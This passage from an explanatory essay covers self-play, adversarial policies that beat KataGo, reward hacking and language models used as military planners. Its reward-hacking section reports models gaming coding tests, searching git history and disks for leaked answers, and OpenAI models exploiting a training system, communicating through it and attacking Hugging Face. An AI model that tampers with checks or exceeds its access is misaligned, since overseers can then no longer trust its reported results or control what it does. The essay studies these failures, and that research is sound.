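The drawback of this guarantee is that the random rule catches half as many shipments as always inspecting A when the smuggler never changes his habits. The inspector could instead watch A until he notices that the smuggler has switched, and then adopt the random rule. Compared with using the rule from the start, his catch rate would be 36 percentage points higher on each day before the switch and 36 points lower on each day between the switch and his noticing it. He would catch more overall only if the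 smuggler takes longer to switch than the inspector takes to notice.

The inspector may notice the change quickly. If the smuggler were still following his old habits, the inspector would go three days without a catch only about 2 per cent of the time. But a run of days without a catch could also mean that the smuggler has given up.

The inspector can also follow Lucas's advice and publish the 40 per cent rule. He loses nothing by doing so, as long as he keeps each day's choice secret. He would do badly if he published a plan to inspect A every day.

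### Learning by self-play

The 40 per cent rule is the inspector's half of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only his own. The inspector can find it with algebra in a game this small. In larger games, researchers often use self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself.

For example, the inspector could simulate both sides and have each repeatedly choose the best reply to everything the other has done so far. The simulated inspector will keep switching roads, but the share of days he spends on A will approach 40 per cent. Self-play thus trains a program against an opponent that adapts, before it faces a real one. Idealised versions of self-play provably reach an equilibrium, but programs for large games can only approximate those versions.

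KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, learned in this way. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could test how its neural network would respond to any position, but could not see the network's parameters.

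The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

They then trained another adversary, using about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's training. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often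 until one move before it lost the ring.

The adversary played Go poorly and lost even to amateurs, but its method was simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's network evaluated ring-shaped groups incorrectly before anyone attacked it, but as far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited this in years of use. The adversary found the error by searching for it, whereas in the Doom experiment the planner's own search found the faults in its model.

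### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later version. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against that version when it searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own method, with over twice as much training on such positions as before. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The third was a new Go program that used a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the error. The team then trained new attackers against each defence. The table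 gives results with the defender examining 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 56 per cent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42 per cent |
| Vision transformer | 78 per cent |

All three attackers used variants of the ring attack, although a person can easily learn to counter it. Another attacker found a different weakness in a version of KataGo trained on the ring attack, and got it to give away two stones for no good reason. This attacker won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did less well when KataGo searched further.

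The defences did provide some protection. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine-round contest when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender to resist them. They suggested that a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, which would require ways of finding attacks with less computing power.

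The transformer's failure ruled out the original network design as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues thought self-play was a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself faces an opponent that misjudges the same positions, so training does little to steer either copy towards them. But the team's experiments did not rule out a more general weakness in neural networks.

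### Go since 2024

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator David Wu says that after training on many more examples, the network correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying research problem unsolved, because groups of stones can interact in so many ways that some unusual combination will still fool the network, while a person can often grasp the idea from a few examples.

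According to KataGo's training log, its developers also began switching its self-play to stronger, more efficient transformer networks in August 2026. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness, so the switch isn't a reason to think the weakness has gone.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo. He lost the first game badly and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But the two sides did not play on equal terms. According to 羊城晚报's account of the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He used a long opening sequence to fill up the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. He won that game by protecting his head start, and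 the account does not mention the ring attack.

### Success with hidden information

Self-play has also worked in games that look more like war. In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. A game can unfold in about 10^175 times as many ways as a game of Go. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a program that used self-play to learn an approximate Nash equilibrium and reached the level of human experts.

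A newer program, Ataraxos, adds a search that improves each move and a neural network that estimates what the hidden pieces are. Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars to train, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). Antipov reported in October 2026 that it had beaten the Stratego world champion (*Шахматы покорены. Покер покорён. Теперь пал блеф вслепую*).

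*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports similar success in an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. A program trained for a week on four graphics processors beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also came first in all ten weekly standings during two months of public play.

The two months of public play are useful evidence about adaptation because regular opponents had time to look for weaknesses. But beating strong players is an easier test than beating an adversary trained to defeat the system. KataGo beat strong players but lost to such an adversary. Tseng and colleagues suggested that methods like DeepNash's might find and remove such weaknesses automatically, but they did not test this.

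### What war and markets lack

Self-play can cope with a great deal of hidden information and a very large number of possible moves, as the results in Stratego and Generals.io show. This makes it harder to blame the failures of military planning on those two difficulties alone. But all these games had a complete set of rules that never changed, and the programmers knew every legal move, what each one did and how to tell who had won.

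The inspector's guarantee also depends on knowing the rules. If the smuggler finds a better hiding place that halves the detection rate on B to 30 per cent, the 40 per cent rule catches only 18 per cent of shipments there. If he opens a third road the inspector doesn't know about, the rule catches none of the shipments on it, and no amount of simulated practice on roads A and B would have prepared the inspector for that.

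A war simulator has the same limitation. Unless it includes insurers, self-play cannot reveal that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz by frightening them. A human red team can supply moves that the simulator's designers overlooked if the controllers allow them, which they often did not in Millennium Challenge.

Designers could instead train the simulator on records of past conflicts, but the opponents in those records were responding to earlier plans and might respond differently to a new one, which is the problem Lucas identified. Self-play inside such a simulator could also reward both sides for exploiting its mistakes. The resulting policies might be close to an equilibrium of the simulated war and still fail in a real war.

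Wars and markets are also not zero-sum. Both sides can lose a war, and a household responding to a tax is usually not trying to harm the government. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows how ordinary adversarial training can fail in such settings. In one game that rewards players for collecting coins, the adversary collected none, so every program it tested scored zero and the test exposed none of their particular weaknesses. A modified method that prevents such sabotage found real weaknesses, such as one program's reliance on players always moving around each other clockwise. Training with this method produced more robust programs, but again in a game whose rules the researchers knew.

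Not knowing the rules of the game is a more basic problem than not knowing what the opponent wants. The inspector must know the roads to guarantee anything, but he can guarantee his 36 per cent without knowing what the smuggler wants. A government can learn how people respond more easily than a general can, because it can announce a tax rule, keep to it for years and measure what millions of households do. A general may fight a particular enemy only once, and that enemy has good reason to hide how it would respond.

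## AI objectives that leave out part of the environment

A Go program has a complete objective because the rules define who has won, but planners outside games rarely have one. A planner can score a plan only on what its world model represents. If the Hondo staff's database has no entry for the hospital that shares the headquarters' power station, the staff cannot give the hospital any weight.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

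*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a machine optimises an incomplete objective. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The machine's proxy objective includes only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps increasing it for as long as it can.

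If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and score higher.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so at that limit each extra unit of one attribute requires a larger reduction in the others than the last. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy. The steps in this table are invented, but they fit those rules.

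| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy objective | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises the true objective, because the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being and little revenue. After the second row, every gain in the proxy lowers the true objective. The last step raises the proxy by only 1 per cent but uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being.

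The loss here is limited because nothing falls below zero. A second theorem gives the condition for unlimited losses, which is roughly that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad for the person. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, continued optimisation will eventually push the true objective below any level. Diminishing returns are a common reason the condition holds.

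Both theorems assume that the attributes compete for resources. If the Hondo hospital ran on its own generators, the strike would not affect it, and the staff could safely leave it out of the objective.

### Defining reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

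J_true(π) > J_true(π′) but J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π).

This has the same form as the definition of an exploitable world model, with a wrong objective in place of a wrong model.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. It ignores the kitchen, so it sometimes gives equal scores to sets of rooms that the owner values differently, but it never scores a worse set above a better one.

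The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. On average, this is worth 1.5 to the owner but scores 0.5 on the proxy. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 and scores 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every such policy is available, a proxy is hackable unless it scores all policies equally or ranks them exactly as the true objective does. The theorem about imperfect world models includes this result as a special case.

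### Wrong models and wrong objectives

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that every case of model exploitation has an equivalent case of reward hacking. Suppose the Hondo staff's model ranks striking the power station above guarding the enemy's ports, when guarding them would really work better. Now give the staff a perfect model and a new objective. For each combination of situation and action, the new objective awards

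R′ = F_strike − F_guard,

where F is how often the combination really occurs under each plan, with later occurrences counting for less. The strike plan beats the guarding plan on this objective by the sum of (F_strike − F_guard)² over all combinations, which is always positive. The staff therefore makes the same mistake with a perfect model and a wrong objective as it did with a wrong model and the right objective.

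A wrong model cannot reproduce every failure that a wrong objective causes. Suppose one objective rewards the staff for each day it sends aircraft out, and another rewards it for each day it keeps them at base. The two objectives rank "always fly" and "never fly" in opposite orders. Both depend only on what the staff does, so a mistake about how the world responds cannot change either score.

The distinction between the two failures is still useful despite the proof. The objective the proof constructs is artificial, and building it requires knowing which two plans the model ranks wrongly. The two failures also need different remedies. A perfect model removes model exploitation but does not protect the hospital's patients if the objective ignores them, and a planner with a correct objective can still rely on fireballs that vanish only in its simulator. Testing plans in the real environment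 against the true objective can reveal both failures, but a bad result alone does not identify the cause. In Laos, for instance, the truck count was a poor proxy and the analysts' map also lacked some of the roads.

### Traffic, epidemics and insulin

In an early systematic experiment, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulators and trained agents on them. The largest neural networks were between 100 and 10,000 times as big as the smallest. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true objective. In four of those five cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

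In one traffic simulation, an AI-controlled car joins a motorway from a slip road. The true objective was short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slightly slowing the cars behind. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there. Average speed rose because the cars on the motorway could go faster and outnumbered the stopped car. But average journey time rose too, because the passengers in the stopped car were stuck.

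In the epidemic simulation, the proxy included health and the economy but omitted the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the public might not accept restrictions before many people were visibly ill.

In the insulin simulation, the proxy was a medical measure of risk, while the true objective was the patient's total cost. Larger networks made patients safer but gave them more insulin. At the prices in the experiment, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented.

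The traffic result is a failure by almost any standard, but whether the other two are failures depends heavily on the choice of true objective. Many patients would pay more to be safer, and a government might accept some protests to keep hospitals from filling up.

With the other four proxies, larger networks did not make results worse. In a flying game, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true objective was the game score. More capable agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their scores rose too. Some agents still found a bug that froze the plane at the start, which let them survive without playing.

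### Correlated until optimised

A proxy can look sound because people choose it under ordinary conditions. In normal traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journeys, and drivers almost never stop permanently on a slip road. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts with a base policy, such as ordinary driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true objective across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising that proxy gives a policy that does worse on the true objective than the base policy.

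Their remedy is to penalise a policy for entering situations, or taking actions in them, that are rare under the base policy. The agent maximises

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²).

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's, r is the correlation, and σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty. They prove that a policy whose gain on the proxy is larger than its penalty must also be better than the base policy on the true objective.

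The usual method penalises only changes in the agent's actions. In the insulin simulator, an agent can give slightly less insulin each time, so that no single dose looks unusual, and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The new penalty covers glucose levels as well as doses.

This table gives the median true score in four of their experiments. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands. Unlike in Pan and colleagues' experiment, the true objective for insulin was the patient's health, and the proxy gave priority to saving money.

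| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual penalty | New penalty | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The new penalty prevented reward hacking in all four cases. In the traffic and insulin cases, it also produced about 85 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true objective. In the epidemic case it produced only 11 per cent, perhaps because the best policy was very different from the base policy.

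These scores use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true objective. A designer who has only a proxy usually cannot do that, but the new penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual one.

### Language models on coding tasks

Developers train language models to repair software by rewarding them when their code passes hidden tests. The tests are a proxy for a correct repair and do not measure how the model arrived at its code. A model can pass by tampering with the tests, by writing code that handles only the tested cases, or by finding the official repair in a later version of the project that someone forgot to delete.

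Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports rates from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5 per cent of the time on coding problems with no honest solution. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts.

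Counting only successful cheating underestimates how often models cheat. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR first looked for cheating in the highest-scoring runs of OpenAI's o3. It found far more when it read every run on the same groups of tasks, because many attempts to cheat had failed.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models look for the answer when there is none to find. Eight models from Chinese developers each attempted 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, three times per task. Gui had deleted later versions of the projects, blocked the internet and limited the models to reading and planning. Nearly every model still searched. Some looked through the project's history for a later fix, some examined the raw storage beneath that history, and some searched the whole disk. More models tended to search on harder tasks, and none did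 on two easy ones, such as correcting an email address.

In one run, a DeepSeek model working on a Linux bug reasoned that benchmark designers often copy a project and roll it back to an earlier version, so the fix might still be there. It looked for leftover versions, tried to reach a Linux website and searched the disk for another copy of the code. It found nothing and wrote its own plan.

Gui thinks models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The method probably also counts some honest work as cheating. For example, Gui accepts that searching the installed packages was reasonable on a task about repairing a build system.

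That search was the only suspicious behaviour Gui recorded for a ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had used an AI auditor to review 731 of the model's attempts at a public benchmark, and Rogero reports that the auditor judged 63 per cent of the successful repairs to have used a known solution. The two results are compatible, because a model may copy an answer that is easy to find but not search hard for one that is missing. On another benchmark, Cursor found that stricter controls cut the model's score from 91 to 82 per cent. This drop measures how much cheating inflated the score, not how often the model cheated, because the model can solve some of the problems even when it can't look up the answers.

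Cheating can also make a model's abilities very hard to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in human working time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

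It is unclear whether more capable language models cheat more often, as Pan and colleagues' results might suggest. Cursor found that newer models generally cheated more, though this trend was much less clear among GPT models. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, on which more capable models cheated less.

### What reduces it

Telling a model not to cheat has had mixed results. In METR's 2025 tests, which Rogero reproduces, the cheating rate was 80 per cent both with and without the words "Please do not cheat". It rose to 95 per cent when METR asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. But an instruction cut Claude Mythos Preview's cheating rate on the impossible problems from 37.5 to 20 per cent.

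Developers can also remove opportunities to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how a model's developers had a separate AI agent look for ways to cheat in their training environments. They fixed the flaws it found and ran it again until it could no longer cheat in any environment. This stops known forms of cheating from earning a reward, but it does not guarantee that a model will stop trying to cheat. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, from the same series, was among the models that searched for answers in Gui's experiment.

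Other researchers change what a model learns from cheating. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models that could tamper with their training environment cheated 99.9 and 78.9 per cent of the time, and solved less than 2 per cent of a set of coding problems. When training gave less weight to answers for which the model's internal activity looked like cheating, the models cheated substantially less and regained much of their coding ability.

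A stranger method, inoculation prompting, presents the cheating as acceptable during training, so that the model does not learn to cheat against instructions. *Countdown-Code* (2026) added a sentence to the training prompt saying that the test would then "pass perfectly". Two models cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time when the prompt included the sentence, and almost never after the researchers removed it. But the models had still learned how to cheat, and a similar prompt might bring the behaviour back.

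*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that versions of an OpenAI model already trained to have good values still learned to cheat when coding tasks rewarded cheating.

### Light optimisation and regular revision

Designers can limit how far they optimise a proxy and can change it along the way, and some of the evidence supports using proxies carefully. In the recommendation example, the true objective rose until the second row of the table. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, smaller networks generally did acceptably, and four of the nine proxies did no harm even with larger networks.

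It is hard to know when to stop optimising, because an agent's behaviour can change suddenly with little warning. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. None was reliable, as each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed regular revision of the proxy. At each review, the person changes the proxy to the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, these are revenue and engagement in the first row, and diversity and well-being in the third. In the second row all four are equal, so the person should stop. The theorem guarantees improvement if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the machine might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch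 it off immediately.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves the related result that, under its assumptions, a proxy corrected with feedback will not lead to a worse policy than the one the designer started with. But whoever revises a proxy must be able to detect the harm it causes, and designers often leave an attribute out because they cannot measure it.

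Revision should be relatively easy in coding, because engineers can read a record of everything the model did. But Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system during training for more than two months before the company noticed because of a crash in early July. OpenAI fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to use the system to communicate. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

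## Language models as military planners

Joint Forces Command's staff built their models of the enemy by hand, but engineers were trying to automate EBO before the command had tested it. At Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, Senglaub designed software to generate alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action (*Course of Action Analysis within an Effects-Based Operational Context*, 2001). The software would propose a series of actions to move the enemy into the desired condition, score the series in a combat simulation, then change it slightly and score it again. Ha and Schmidhuber later trained their Doom agent with a similar kind of search.

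Senglaub thought effects-based planning depended on predicting the enemy's response, so he included a model of the enemy, with rules such as placing a weapon wherever high ground overlooks a choke point. He also ran a simple game in which an attacker and a defender each chose one of ten strategies. For the first 200 rounds, only the attacker could learn from the results, and it moved quickly towards strategy 8. Once the defender began to learn too, the attacker started to abandon strategy 8 for strategies 1 and 4.

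Senglaub's design needed experts to write down rules for each enemy. A language model can produce a plan from an ordinary written description.

### From a prompt to a plan

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a planning system built at the US Army Research Laboratory using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In the test mission, 16 friendly units have to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

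The prompt assigns the model the role of a commander's assistant and includes short extracts from military doctrine, such as a list of the forms of attack. The staff adds the mission, the terrain and the exact coordinates of every unit on both sides. Within seconds, the model writes a plan with a name, a short justification and one order for each friendly unit. Each order is either to move to a point, fighting any enemy units on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit.

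The commander looks at the plan on a map and asks for changes in plain language. Once he approves the plan, the system runs it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The plan earns 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and loses 10 for each friendly unit that dies or retreats across the bridge.

Even without feedback, COA-GPT's text-only plans scored higher on average than those of earlier AI systems, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. With feedback, the best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's score. But COA-GPT lost more units than the others. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because its units followed their opening orders to the end, while the expert and the earlier systems could keep changing their orders during the battle.

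These results rest on less evidence than they seem to. Each average covers 50 simulated battles, but these came from only five plans, each run ten times, and a plan plays out almost the same way each time in StarCraft II. Every plan also received the same feedback. One instruction specified which unit should hold the northern bridge and how to divide the rest of the ground force against the enemy's artillery, so some of the improvement came from a person's tactical idea.

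COA-GPT is a research prototype, unlike the Maven targeting system that American forces reportedly used in Iran.

### Who wrote the enemy?

COA-GPT has three separate pictures of the enemy. The first is the staff's list of enemy units, which contains no uncertainty. The second is whatever the language model learned about armies from its training text. The model may use this when it writes orders, but the prompt doesn't include a question about what the enemy will do, and the plan's format has no place for a prediction.

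The third picture is a script in the simulator, and it alone determines how the enemy behaves when the system scores a plan. The scenario's designers programmed the enemy to move to fixed positions at three river crossings and fire at anything within range, while its aircraft fly a fixed patrol. This enemy cannot make the kind of unwelcome moves that the controllers in Millennium Challenge had to forbid Red from making. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge the problem and want future simulators to represent the enemy commander's intentions.

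*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a more active enemy matters by comparing Blue and Red plans in 50 invented scenarios. Blue won 92 per cent of the time when Red used a single random plan, and 82 per cent when Red generated eight and used the best. The plans came from simple random sampling, not a language model. The benchmark rates each side's plan separately and then compares the ratings, so it gives Red no credit for exploiting a particular weakness in Blue's plan. A real opponent could exploit one, so Blue's win rate might fall further.

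Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, had recent language models plan air attacks on a defended command centre in a two-dimensional simulator. They tested the plans against three defenders. The first followed fixed rules, and the second was GLM-5, a general-purpose language model. The third used a small language model they had trained on simulator recordings to predict where the attackers would go. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

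| Planner | Scenario | Fixed rules | GLM-5 | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easy | 58.7 | 100 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difficult | 54.7 | 73.3 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Easy | 53.3 | 53.3 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Difficult | 65.3 | 100 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Easy | 6.7 | 66.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Difficult | 4.0 | 33.3 | 1.3 |

The trained predictor was the toughest opponent in every row. GLM-5 was never tougher than the fixed rules and was usually much weaker, although some of its percentages appear to come from only a few runs. A staff that used a general-purpose model as the enemy in this simulator would have become overconfident in its plans.

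A trained predictor does not always make a defender harder to beat. Huang and colleagues first trained one that treated all units as equally important. Four of seven attack plans did better against a defender using it than against a defender with no predictor. One plan's success rate rose from 62 to 90 per cent, perhaps because decoys caused errors in the predictions. When they retrained the predictor to give bombers more weight, the same plan succeeded 53 per cent of the time.

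### Forecasting an opponent's next move

Early war-game studies of language models were mostly about whether the models would start or worsen a war. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) was partly a response to a report that the US Defense Department was testing five models as planners. Rivera and colleagues worried that officers might come to follow a model's advice with little thought. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), their main finding was that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents.

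*WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested this last ability directly. In one task, models and human volunteers had to work out a war-game player's attitude to risk and reward from his moves. In another, they were told a player's attitudes and had to predict his next move. Three groups of people scored between 78 and 86 overall, while the best of three language models, DeepSeek R1, scored 49. It scored only 22 when predicting the moves of players it had been told were cautious. These models are long out of date, so the gap is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

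Payne's own study used newer models and recorded their forecasts. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the other's next action, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne placed the 30 available actions on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

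| Model | Average error in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66 per cent | 6 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51 per cent | 8 per cent |

The scale makes these figures hard to interpret. A formal diplomatic protest is worth 3 points and a border incursion 50, so a model that forecast a protest would still count as within 50 points if an incursion occurred instead. Near the top of the scale, neighbouring actions can be more than 100 points apart.

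The worst errors came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, usually because it was too restrained, but won six of eight when there was one. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would mobilise its conventional forces on the last turn, but it chose multiple nuclear strikes, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had relied on a pattern of behaviour that made sense only while there were more turns to come, the same kind of mistake Lucas had warned economists about.

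No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. This seriously limits the use of such models for testing effects-based plans, which often aim to make the enemy give in. If the simulated enemy never does, the staff cannot find out which pressures might work. The scenarios may partly explain the result, since several described backing down as disastrous for the players.

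### A return to the body count?

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army thinks that planning software could revive old mistakes. He compares COA-GPT's scoring with the body counts that American commanders used in Vietnam. He argues that the score leaves out morale, civilian harm and the enemy's will to fight, and assumes that the planner knows every unit's position. He draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, who emphasised chance, unreliable information and the enemy's reactions. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military language models, also warns that rewarding casualties or captured ground could repeat the errors of attrition warfare.

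COA-GPT's scoring rule supports much of this criticism. Suppose one plan gets 12 units across the river, destroys ten enemy units and loses six, scoring 120 + 100 − 60 = 160. Another gets 12 units across by going around the enemy, destroys two and loses one, scoring 120 + 20 − 10 = 130. The first plan scores higher even though it loses five more friendly units, and neither plan gets any points for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

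The comparison with Vietnam is weaker in other respects. American units often exaggerated the number of enemy dead, whereas a simulator counts simulated casualties correctly. COA-GPT also calculates the score only after the commander approves the plan, so it does not search for plans that exploit the scoring rule. Adding an automatic search like the one Senglaub designed would remove that protection.

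Gallitelli does not want armies to reject the technology. He points out that a human staff usually has time to compare only two or three plans, while software can generate dozens. He proposes a new version of COA-GPT that would estimate the probabilities of different outcomes, report its confidence and revise the plan during the battle. This would help with known uncertainties, such as whether a bridge is still standing. But the model would still have to include the enemy's possible moves, and adding confidence levels to the wrong list of moves would not have solved Blue's problem in Lebanon or Iran.

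### Many agents and one enemy

Two Finnish officers, Liikola and Blomvall (2025), are more hopeful. In *Beyond Linear Planning*, they criticise planners for treating the enemy as a fixed hierarchy that will collapse if they strike the right nodes. They argue that many AI agents, working with one another and with people, could track how an enemy's critical points shift and suggest options that a military bureaucracy would not consider. Farmer (2021), in *Boids Cycling Boyd's Loop*, had already proposed that AI search forward from the present against an adapting enemy instead of planning backwards from a desired end state.

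Searching forward would correct one weakness of EBO by making the planner consider the enemy's reply at each step. But the search would still need a model to predict those replies. Liikola and Blomvall concede that armies could bring back mechanistic planning if they use AI mainly to simplify data.

The experiments so far offer only limited support for using many agents. Huang and colleagues' planner divides the work between agents that find routes, assess them, write the plan and check it. It succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the fixed-rules defender, compared with 72 per cent for a single model writing the plan in one step. This is a real improvement, but the agents work in a fixed order, much like a conventional staff, and none of them plays the enemy.

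Vidra and colleagues included simulated opponents. Five Blue agents proposed plans, Red agents attacked those plans, and the program revised the best two. Blue's revised plans won 82 per cent of the time, the same rate as its original plans against the best of eight Red replies. The revisions did not clearly reduce the damage that Red's strongest reply could do.

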